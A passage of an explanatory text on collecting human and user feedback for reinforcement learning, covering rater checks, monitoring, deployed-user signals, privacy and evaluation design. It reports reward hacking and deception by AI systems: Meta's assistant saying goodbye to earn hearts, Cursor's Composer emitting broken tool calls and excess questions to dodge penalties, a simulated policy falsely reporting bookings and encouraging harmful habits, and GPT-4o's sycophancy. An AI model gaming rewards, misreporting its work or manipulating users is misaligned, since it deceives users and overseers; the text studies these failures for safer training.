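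The formula also assumes independent errors, so asking one person 270 times doesn't help. If most raters believe that copied sentences are a sign of accuracy, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

For training a reward model, 270 labels are usually better used on 270 different pairs, since fitting the model averages out errors across the pairs. Majority votes are more useful when the platform needs one trustworthy answer, for example to check its raters.

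### Why a set of check questions ages

Yuan and colleagues tested such checks in Uni-RLHF with crowdworkers who had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. Experts labelled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left across traffic, and the crowdworkers judged clips from the same task in three settings. In the first, they saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five worked examples with the researchers' reasoning. In the third, the platform also mixed in a few pairs with known expert answers and discarded labels from work that fell below a set accuracy. Each addition significantly improved agreement with the experts, which reached 98% in the third setting.

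The examples probably taught people something. The filter's effect is harder to interpret, because discarding work from people who disagree with the experts on some pairs will tend to raise agreement on the rest. The test also covered only one task and used stored clips. In online training, new clips would gradually become less like the ones the experts had checked.

Suppose the pairs used to check raters show one car crashing and another turning safely. Once the policy has stopped crashing, raters need to judge which of two safe turns is smoother. A rater could pass every check and still guess on the current pairs. Raters may also start to recognise the old clips and judge them more carefully than the rest.

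Taking new check pairs at random from the current policy creates a different problem. Suppose a rater must match the expert on at least 8 of 10 check pairs. A rater who is right 90% of the time on clear pairs passes with 93% probability. If the new pairs have a score gap of 0.2, an equally careful rater is right only 55% of the time. That rater passes with 10% probability and someone who clicks at random passes with 5%, so the filter would discard nearly everybody.

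Good check pairs need to look current and still have a clear answer, so experts have to keep finding new ones. Reference pairs for measuring drift have to stay the same, so a platform needs a separate set for each purpose.

Yuan and colleagues also reviewed labels during collection and improved the task description to address common problems. This is sensible, but it deliberately changes the raters' standards. A team that does this during training should have raters relabel some old pairs under the new description to see which earlier labels still hold.

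### Hypotheses about feedback quality

In their paper on RLHF-Blender, Metz and colleagues list six influences on the quality of feedback: its type, the task, the progress of training, and the rater's personality, knowledge and mental effort. They propose these as subjects for experiments but do not measure their effects. They think studies can isolate the first three directly but the rater's characteristics only in part. They later describe feedback as depending jointly on the state of the person, the interface and the agent, and give exhaustion as an example of a person's state.

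Live training mixes these influences. As a chat assistant improves, its answers may become longer and more technical, so judging them becomes harder and takes more knowledge and effort. Logs from one run can't separate the influences, but an experiment with stored outputs could. One group of raters would see clips in the order the policy produced them, and another would see the same clips shuffled. If the groups judged identical pairs differently, the order must have influenced them. Having half of each group rate clips with sliders instead of comparing pairs would show whether comparisons are less sensitive to what raters have seen before.

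A researcher could test the effect of effort by randomly assigning long and short pairs to the beginning and end of a session. If tired raters make more mistakes mainly on long pairs, the platform should show those pairs early or pay for shorter sessions. Without such a test, quality might seem to fall late in the day only because the remaining pairs are harder.

### Live monitoring and the power to stop

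Monitoring has to keep up with training. In the earlier system, with 50 raters, 1,500 labels an hour and an update after every 64 labels, using 5% of the labels for check pairs gives 75 checks an hour. A fall in the group's accuracy from 90% to 80% would probably be visible within an hour or two. But each rater answers only 1.5 checks an hour, so ten checks on one person take nearly seven hours, during which the policy changes about 150 times.

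New raters can start with a screening session whose labels are not used for training. If a rater becomes careless later, the team can refit the reward model without that person's labels. If the policy was trained directly on those labels, as in online DPO, the team may have to return to an earlier version of it. Some warning signs can be detected without collecting extra labels, such as very fast answers, a sudden rise in ties or a rater who nearly always picks the clip on the left.

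Raters may also notice a fault that none of these measures detects, so they need a way to act on it. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot study, the trainer could pause and resume training with a hand-held controller. Zhang and colleagues describe a system in which a person blocks an agent's catastrophic actions, and a program learns from those decisions to block similar ones. In some of Abramson and colleagues' sessions, a second person took over the agent when it was failing, then handed back control.

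Those people each watched one agent continuously, whereas a crowdworker who sees two short answers can't easily tell whether a strange one is typical. If each of 50 raters raised a false alarm in one shift out of 100, 39% of shifts would have at least one. A stop button should therefore pause the updates and alert someone who can look at more outputs, without discarding the run. A pause would have been enough to interrupt the overnight run that Ziegler and colleagues lost to a reversed reward.

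### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Raters and staff can intervene sensibly only if they can recognise a harmful update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, a program replaced the agent's policy with the similar, pre-trained policy that agreed best with the corrections so far. One group only received a notice of the update. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

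In the group that had no choice, 74% of updates improved performance on the corrected board, but only 65% improved average performance over 18 boards. When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the most contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the corrected board, although all participants knew that updates could do harm. The corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. People who saw it also felt more strongly that the display showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

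A platform that replays the situation a rater has just corrected may therefore satisfy raters while hiding damage in other situations. The better display is hard to copy because Solomon and colleagues found the most contrasting board by using the true reward function, which they had also explained to the participants. A real platform would have to choose examples by how much the policies' behaviour differs, or by reward model scores, which may be wrong.

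Showing people these changes could also alter their labels, just as the virtual dog's history altered its trainers' ratings. A cautious design would have one group of reviewers compare old and new policies on contrasting examples and decide whether training should continue. A separate group of raters would label pairs for the reward model without being told which version produced an output or how well training is going.

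## Learning from users of a deployed system

Raters are asked to judge outputs, but the users of a product come for something else, such as working code or a recipe, and most leave without rating the answer. Their behavior still contains information about the policy, and a popular product produces far more of this information than a team of raters could. A training program can use it only after someone has decided how to turn it into a reward.

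### From use to reward

Users give three kinds of feedback. A *rating* is a judgement that the user chooses to record, such as a thumbs-up. A *correction* shows how to improve the output, either in words ("add some figures") or through an edit to the policy's text. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which the developer infers a judgement, such as keeping a suggested edit or undoing it.

Systems usually turn ratings into rewards by training a model to predict the ratings. A correction can be compared with the original output, as in RLHF-Blender, or used as an example for the policy to imitate. Implicit feedback needs a rule for assigning rewards, such as +1 for an edit still in the code a day later and −1 for one the user removed. Such a rule will sometimes be wrong, because people keep bad edits they haven't noticed and delete good ones when their plans change.

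Users also choose the tasks, so their satisfaction can change even when the policy doesn't. Suppose 90% of people who ask for a joke like the answer, and 60% of those who ask about tax. If jokes grow from 50% to 80% of requests and the rest are about tax, satisfaction rises from 75% to 84%. A rater's comparison avoids this problem because both responses answer the same prompt, but a user normally sees only one response.

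Bad outputs do more harm when they reach users. In the earlier three-answer example, one large update produced a policy that gave the worst answer 82% of the time, and 20 labels were enough to reveal the mistake. If users rate one answer in 1,000, the product has to serve 20,000 answers to collect 20 ratings, and about 16,000 of the answers served would be the worst one. Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. A programmer can accept a suggestion in seconds and find the bug in it months later.

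### Ratings that most users never give

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chat assistant to earn more heart reactions. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of its responses. The team labelled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and fitted a reward model to predict the probability of a heart.

Hearts were too rare for the model to learn much from, so the team raised their share of the million training examples to 10%. This multiplied the odds of a heart by 111, so a prediction of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.1%. The order of the responses stays the same, which was enough because policy training picked the best of four responses.

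Counting silence as 0 causes a more serious problem. If only pleased users leave hearts, then

P(heart) = P(user is pleased) × P(a pleased user leaves a heart).

Suppose one response pleases 80% of users, and 0.1% of those users leave a heart. Another pleases 60% but ends with a warm goodbye, so 0.2% of the pleased users leave a heart. The heart rates are 0.08% and 0.12%, so the reward model scores the worse response higher.

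Something like this happened at Meta. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and varied only the weight on hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (95% interval) | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
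|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% (+0.7% to +18.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% (+19% to +37%) | −16% | 2.8% |

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, which Han and colleagues call reward hacking. The reward model had looked reliable beforehand because, across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. But the team had not trained any of those versions to raise the score, so the correlation could not show what would happen once a policy was trained to do so.

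*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes a reward model that corrects for the same two difficulties: silence is not necessarily negative feedback, and the people who respond are not a random sample. In the example above, dividing each heart rate by the probability that a pleased user reacts would recover the true figures of 80% and 60%. That probability is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many silent users were pleased. Developers could find out by asking a random sample of them a short question, although some would not answer that either.

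The choice of signal can matter as much as the correction. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and let it learn from more than 1,400 encounters with the public. The robot had six speech settings, each combining one of three speeds with either concise or detailed answers. The learning method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible success rate for each setting from its record so far and uses the setting with the highest draw. Settings with little data are therefore still tried, while those that keep failing are soon used only rarely, which limits how many people encounter them.

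The researchers ran the robot with three definitions of success. When success meant a rating of at least 6 out of 7, the robot most often gave detailed answers at normal speed. It favoured concise answers at normal speed when the conversation had to end with thanks or a farewell, and slow, concise answers when the visitor only had to speak twice. Fast, detailed answers had the highest success rate when the visitor only had to speak twice, with 70 successes in 117 encounters. The robot also tried them in eight conversations under the farewell reward, and none ended with a farewell. Eight conversations is a small sample, and the three conditions did not all run on the same floor at the same time. Still, someone who wanted engaged visitors could reasonably have chosen any of the three rewards.

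### Learning from what users correct

A complaint can explain what was wrong, so it can give more information than the single bit in a heart. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model classified 26.5% of the users' messages as new attempts with feedback, such as a request for more detail, and only 1.25% as praise.

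The researchers, most of them at Meta, had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model's win rate against ChatGPT's answers, as judged by another language model, rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. A control version, which wrote its new answers without seeing those messages, reached 46.3%. The users' feedback therefore accounts for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain, and the rest came from the training procedure.

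The complaints were also noisy. Training improved results by 23.4 points with the quality filter, which discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and by only 2.5 points without it. Data from 1,268 users also gave better results than an equal amount from ten.

All these experiments used fixed data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had the smaller model write new replies between them, so each complaint was paired with an answer the user had never seen. A second method scored fresh responses during training by how well they suited a summary of the user's history, but no user reacted to those responses. The mathematics experiments used simulated users, who only pointed out which step was wrong. The researchers expect, but have not shown, that learning from live users would bring major gains.

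*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) skips the rewrite and instead compares the model's original behaviour with what it would have done had it already seen the user's next message. For example, if seeing a complaint about length makes the model less likely to write a long introduction, training makes it less likely to write one in future. This method, again using stored WildChat conversations, improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks.

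*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that learns from live corrections to code, using what programmers finally write. When the editor asks for a suggestion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between them until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats that text as the correct answer. A language model cuts the text down to the next logical unit, and a second check removes broken code, passwords and personal information. The policy then trains to reproduce the result, so the system needs no reward model. It also needs no ratings, because a user who ignores a suggestion still writes the code that should have appeared.

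Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This is weaker evidence for continual learning than it appears, because the main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests from the product's 10,000 daily users. Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to successive improvements in how they extracted, checked and mixed the examples. They also warn that a user's final code may be a quick compromise, which a policy that learns from it will then suggest to other people.

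### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The code editor Cursor runs a much faster, five-stage loop for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. Its main argument for using live feedback is that a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer.

1. Collect. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. One cycle covers billions of tokens.
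2. Convert. Data pipelines turn these responses into rewards.
3. Update. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Check. The team runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. Deploy. If the results are good, the new version goes live behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and its users supply the next cycle's data.

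The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This is batched collection with very short rounds. Jackson and colleagues want the rounds short so that the data come from the version being trained, or one very close to it. Even with such recent data, the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. The researchers expect older data to make training harder still and over-optimisation more likely. For instance, if users of one version complain that it writes too few comments, and ten updates in a row rely on those complaints, Composer may go on adding comments long after users have had enough.

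A short cycle also restricts which feedback the system can use. Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour, soon enough for this cycle. If the developers waited a week to see whether an edit survived, the version that wrote it would be about 34 releases old. Fast training therefore favours outcomes that appear quickly, whether or not they matter most to the user. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

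In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without uncertainty intervals, sample sizes or starting values. It is unclear whether the first two are relative changes. If 80% of edits survived before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 81.8%, and a rise of 2.28 percentage points would bring it to 82.3%. Jackson and colleagues also do not make clear whether these measures formed part of the reward. If they did, the results show that training improved the measures it targeted, but not necessarily that users got better code.

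### Two reward hacks and the missing data behind them

Composer sometimes produces an invalid tool call, for example a request to read a file in the wrong format. At first, Cursor's pipeline discarded these cases. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded cases never received a negative reward.

Suppose, for example, that a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. Trying then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes trying less likely. Because the probabilities of Composer's possible actions must add up to 1, a broken call, which training ignores, becomes more likely. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, trying earns +0.8 on average, so Composer keeps trying. Broken calls therefore become more common only on tasks where failure is likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting a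 broken call as a negative example, which makes its reward of −1 worse than the average for trying.

Discarding these cases would also have made the success rate misleading. Suppose the policy succeeds at 30 of 100 hard tasks. If it breaks the call on 60 of the 70 it would have failed, the remaining data show 30 successes in 40 tasks. The measured rate rises from 30% to 75% with no benefit to users.

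The second hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. If an edit has a probability p of earning +1 and otherwise earns −1, its average reward is 2p − 1, while a question earns 0. The policy therefore earns more on average by asking whenever p is below 50%, even if the request is clear. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but did not publish the new rule. One possible remedy is to deduct 0.3 for each question, which would lower the threshold to 35%.

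In both cases, the policy could influence whether the system recorded a failure. Leaving out an outcome has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, which is better for the policy than a negative reward. A platform should therefore assign an outcome to every task, including those that end in an error, a question or the user's departure. It should calculate success rates over all tasks and track what share of each policy version's tasks lack a clear outcome.

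Tencent's acceptance rate needs the same check, because Echo also trains the policy to stay silent when a suggestion would be unwelcome. If users accept 257 of 1,000 suggestions and the policy learns to withhold 280 that they would have rejected, the acceptance rate rises from 25.7% to 35.7% (257 of 720). This matches the reported improvement without any additional useful suggestions. Withholding suggestions probably does not explain the whole improvement, since the AI-written share of users' code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

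### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a policy more to exploit, but claim that hacking is "harder for the model to get away with" because people who need working code will object, so each hack acts as a bug report. Their own examples give this limited support, since monitoring caught the excess questions and they don't credit user reports with exposing either hack. Cursor staff have also used automated monitoring tools to catch hacks where no users were involved. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that the company's model solved some artificial tasks by recovering deleted code from leftover files.

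Users can expose a hack only if they can see it and dislike it. They do both when a broken tool call leaves their job undone. They won't expose flattery, because they like it, or a false report of success, because they can't tell it is false.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested such cases with simulated users. In each round, language models playing the users gave thumbs up or down to the policy's responses. The researchers then trained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad. In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

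In another setting, users asked a chatbot for therapy-like advice, and some approved when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The policy learned to recognise these users from cues in their messages and to encourage only them, even when they were 2% of users. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it either.

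The obvious remedies only partly worked. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the policy stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. The experiment shows that a policy may learn bad behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. It can't show how many real people would, because the simulated users were designed to do so. Williams and colleagues also point out that users are easier to exploit than hired raters, because a conversation reveals a lot about the user but usually nothing about the rater.

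A milder version reached the public five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. As a hypothetical example, if a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on the user ratings, the flattering answer gets the higher combined reward when the ratings have more than half the weight of the main reward. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the incident can't show how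 much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns. The reward had used the same kind of evidence, so the test was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for flattery and chose to trust the positive user data, which it later called the wrong decision.

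By Sunday 27 April, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

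This gives Cursor's claim some support, since a large population of users helped reveal within days what the tests had missed. But they did so only after the update had reached everyone, and the earlier, smaller group of users had liked it. Meta's goodbyes show the same weakness, because hearts increased while the hack spread. Live feedback is most useful for exposing failures that get in users' way. Failures that users enjoy or can't see need separate checks by people who can see what the policy did and have no reason to enjoy it.

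### Consent, privacy and unequal participation

Someone who asks a chatbot to correct an answer may not want to help train it. A platform should therefore store each user's permission with the data and check it again before every refit, because people can change their minds. The mall robot's researchers let people opt out of the video recordings. Companies also need to protect their secrets, and Dong and colleagues call for code taken from live sessions to be rigorously anonymised.

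If a platform anonymises its records by removing every link to users, it can no longer find a user's records when asked to erase them. One solution is to label records with pseudonyms and keep the key linking pseudonyms to users in a separate, restricted store. This also preserves the rater identifier that the platform needs to diagnose problems.

Deleting a user's records does not remove their effect on models already trained on them. If Cursor's cycle ran without a break, a user who asked for deletion after 30 days would have contributed to up to 144 versions, each built on the one before. Removing that influence exactly would require going back to the version before the user's first contribution and repeating the training without that user's data. Removal is easier in a system that starts each round from the original policy and refits its reward model from scratch, because the next round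 can leave the records out. A developer who expects many deletion requests has a reason to choose that design, or at least to keep occasional checkpoints and a list of the data used to train each one.

Consent also changes whose preferences the policy learns. Suppose professionals account for 80% of a product's use and hobbyists for 20%. If 5% of the professionals and 50% of the hobbyists allow training, hobbyists supply 71% of the data. Weighting each professional's record by 20 and each hobbyist's by 2 restores the original proportions. The correction works only if the professionals who agree resemble those who refuse, which is doubtful if the refusals come from banks and hospitals.

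Response rates differ in the same way among people who have consented. At Meta, hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the heart-trained versions made their largest gains in emotional conversations. Rare ratings are also easy to manipulate. A million responses yield about 1,000 hearts, so a group that added 100 false ones would supply 9% of the total. Limiting how much each account can contribute reduces this risk and stops the heaviest users from dominating the data.

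After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI planned to offer some updates first to volunteers in an opt-in "alpha" phase. Volunteers know they may encounter bad behaviour, so testing new versions on them is fairer. But they are also likely to be enthusiasts, so their approval is a poor predictor of how an update will affect someone who turns to the assistant in distress.

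## Testing an online feedback system fairly

Suppose a team wants to know whether choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement works better than choosing them at random. It has a log of a run in which raters labelled 20,000 random pairs, one for each prompt. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, so the log has a label for the pair the disagreement rule would have chosen in only about one prompt in 120, or about 167 of the 20,000. Even those labels soon lose their value, because a policy trained on different labels would have generated different responses.

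Each method collects its own labels as it runs, so researchers can't use a dataset saved from one run to tell which labels another method would have requested or what it would have learned. They have to run both methods from the start to compare them.

### Reward models, policies and whole loops

A *reward-model test* measures how well a reward model predicts labels it hasn't trained on. A *policy test* compares the outputs of finished policies. In a *loop test*, each method starts from the same policy, gathers its own labels and trains on them, and researchers then compare the resulting policies.

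A reward model that predicts preferences accurately doesn't necessarily produce a good policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) fitted reward models to 52,326 preferences on simulated control tasks. The models predicted test preferences accurately, but policies trained on them earned far less true reward than policies trained on the true reward. Yet the reward models scored the worse policies higher.

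Policy tests don't evaluate the process that produced each policy. Cursor's A/B tests, for example, compared versions of Composer, so they can't show whether a weekly cycle would have achieved the same improvement at lower cost. Only a loop test includes the effects of query choice, delay and refitting.

### Scripted raters

Loop tests need many labels, so researchers usually replace people with a program. A *scripted rater* reads the true reward from the simulator and prefers the clip with the higher total. PEBBLE's main experiments used a script that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, added five imperfect versions. If clip A has a total reward of 12 and clip B has 10, the six simulated teachers answer as follows:

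| Teacher | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher total | A |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities | A 88% of the time |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | A 90% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold | No label, with a threshold of 15 |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close | A tie, with a threshold of 3 |
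| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next | B, if A earned its reward early and B late |

The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Every method gets the same number of queries, and its score is the reward it earns divided by the reward of an agent trained on the true reward function. Lee and colleagues ran each version ten times. PEBBLE and an updated form of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues learned well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip worked better than Oracle. Asking more queries early in training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, was not much better than spacing them evenly.

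These teachers help show which kinds of error a method tolerates, but each has only one flaw. They also answer instantly, so the test doesn't measure the effects of delay. A researcher could add a delay by holding back each answer for, say, 16 updates.

Most of the teachers keep the same standard throughout training. The Equal teacher is an exception in *RIME* (2024), which follows B-Pref's settings. It declares a tie when the total rewards of two clips differ by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip's length. With 50-step clips and 1,000-step episodes, this threshold is 1 when the policy earns 200 per episode and 4 when it earns 800. A pair whose totals differ by 2 therefore gets a clear preference early in training and a tie later. This imitates a rater whose standards rise, but only in one fixed way.

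### Learned raters and AI raters

Chat responses have no true reward that a script can read. Researchers can instead use a *learned simulated rater*, a model fitted to earlier human labels, or an *AI rater*, a general language model prompted to judge the responses.

In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for batched training with a learned rater in place of people, because they considered online human feedback "usually infeasible" for open-source groups with limited resources. They fitted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to public preference datasets and tried two forms of rater. One was an ordinary reward model, and the other read both responses and gave probabilities for the answers "A" and "B". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted preference for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. They shuffled the order of the responses in training because such models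 can favour whichever comes first.

This was the accuracy of each rater on a public test set:

| Rater | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompted only | 93.6% | 44.3% | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Reward model | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| Pairwise model | 98.3% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 94.7% |

On hard chat pairs, the prompted model did worse than chance, and both trained models were wrong about a third of the time. Newer AI raters may be much more accurate. But any fixed model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pairs, so collecting more of its labels doesn't average those mistakes out.

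In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the test couldn't reveal where the simulator's preferences differ from people's. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) took its labels from a 27-billion-parameter reward model but judged the policies with AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with its own language-model judge. A separate judge is better, but it may share some of the labeling model's errors. *SIMPLEMIX* also reported separate results for mathematics, coding, creative writing and recommendations.

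### People in the loop

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran complete training loops with feedback from people and with feedback from a script. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the reward model trained on the majority answers for 100 of those pairs. The rounds came every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000. After the first round, the human and scripted loops produced different clips.

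The table gives each robot's reward as a share of what training on the true reward achieved:

| Period | Rater | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

If the test had stopped with the last label, the two would have looked equally good. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can no longer guide a robot well once its behaviour is close to the target. But the 50 people agreed more with each other in the last round than in the first. They may have agreed on something other than the true reward. For example, the robot that people trained to walk ran instead. The true reward function produced the scripted labels and also scored the robots, so any such difference counted against the human labels, whether or not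 it was a mistake.

In the first round, people and the script judged the same clips. Robots trained on the human labels scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 against 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for the script. The two sets of labels matched on only 58% to 75% of pairs. People often labeled pairs as ties and the script never did, which fits B-Pref's finding that ties can help.

The study used about 280,000 judgements from 2,033 people. Its ten runs with human labels appear to use different samples of judgements that were collected once for each task. If so, differences between the runs show how much training varies, but not how much the result would change with a second crowd.

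Most tests with people are far smaller. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 queries during training. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference, and the researchers asked the volunteers to avoid ties, which may have made their answers more like a script's. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers themselves acted as the two raters and answered 200 queries each. They say this demonstrates feasibility and does not measure how non-experts behave. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a stronger design with 50 people, in which training continues after their feedback ends. It reports results for the whole group and for the 15 people who gave the best feedback.

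### Crowd and scripted labels on stored behaviour

Uni-RLHF (2024), a newer benchmark than B-Pref, includes crowdworkers' labels for 30 tasks. Yuan and colleagues used it to compare crowd and scripted labels on stored behaviour. They fitted a separate reward model to each set of labels, used it to score the stored steps, and trained a policy on the scored steps with an offline algorithm. Nobody labelled clips from the policy as it trained, so these experiments do not test the online feedback loop. All scores are averages over three runs.

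With 2,000 labelled pairs per game, crowd labels gave higher scores than scripted labels on all five Atari games. The largest gap was on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The policy scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, compared with 79.9 with the game's own reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple sum of rewards misses. If neither clip contains a broken brick, the two totals are equal, but a person can see that one paddle is about to miss the ball. The gap was tiny on three of the other games, including Pong, where the policy scored 18.6 with crowd labels and 18.5 with scripted ones.

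On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, the results depended on the training algorithm and the reward model. These are the average scores for two of the algorithms, IQL and TD3BC:

| Algorithm and reward model | Crowd labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 51.9 | 74.8 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 71.8 | 63.3 |

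With TD3BC, whether crowd or scripted labels look better depends on the reward model. With IQL, the two kinds of labels have nearly equal averages, so a researcher who tried only IQL would conclude that scripts can replace people. Those averages also hide differences between datasets. With the simple network, crowd labels scored 17 points higher than scripted labels on one dataset of the one-legged Hopper and 13 points lower on another.

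*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made a similar offline comparison with five runs per dataset. Across seven datasets, its method averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the difference came from one Walker dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Results with scripted labels may therefore be close to results with human labels on most tasks but far off on one.

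### How many comparisons and how many runs

For chat assistants, the usual measure is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one policy's response. Suppose the true win rate is 52%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900 comparisons.

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the significance level and the power, 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. At two minutes each, the comparisons take 163 hours. Detecting a win rate of 60% would take only about 200 comparisons.

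The formula assumes independent comparisons, but a person's quirks can affect many of their answers. If 49 people each make 100 comparisons, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 4,900 comparisons are then worth about 820 independent ones. Repeating the same prompts has a similar effect.

Even 4,900 independent comparisons measure only how two particular policies compare, and a second run of each method would produce two different policies. If method A's policies beat method B's 52% of the time on average, but the true win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single pair of runs has about a 26% chance of producing a measured win rate below 50%.

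With 4,900 comparisons per pair of runs, the researcher needs about 19 pairs, or 93,000 comparisons in total, to detect the 2-point advantage. With 500 comparisons per pair, the researcher needs about 28 pairs but only 14,000 comparisons. Using more runs with fewer comparisons each therefore saves rating time, but it requires more training and more labels.

Three runs per method are very few. If two methods are equally good, all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other in 10% of experiments, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the methods give one method the top three. A consistent lead across many tasks is stronger evidence than a large gap on one.

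### When logged labels can replace a new test

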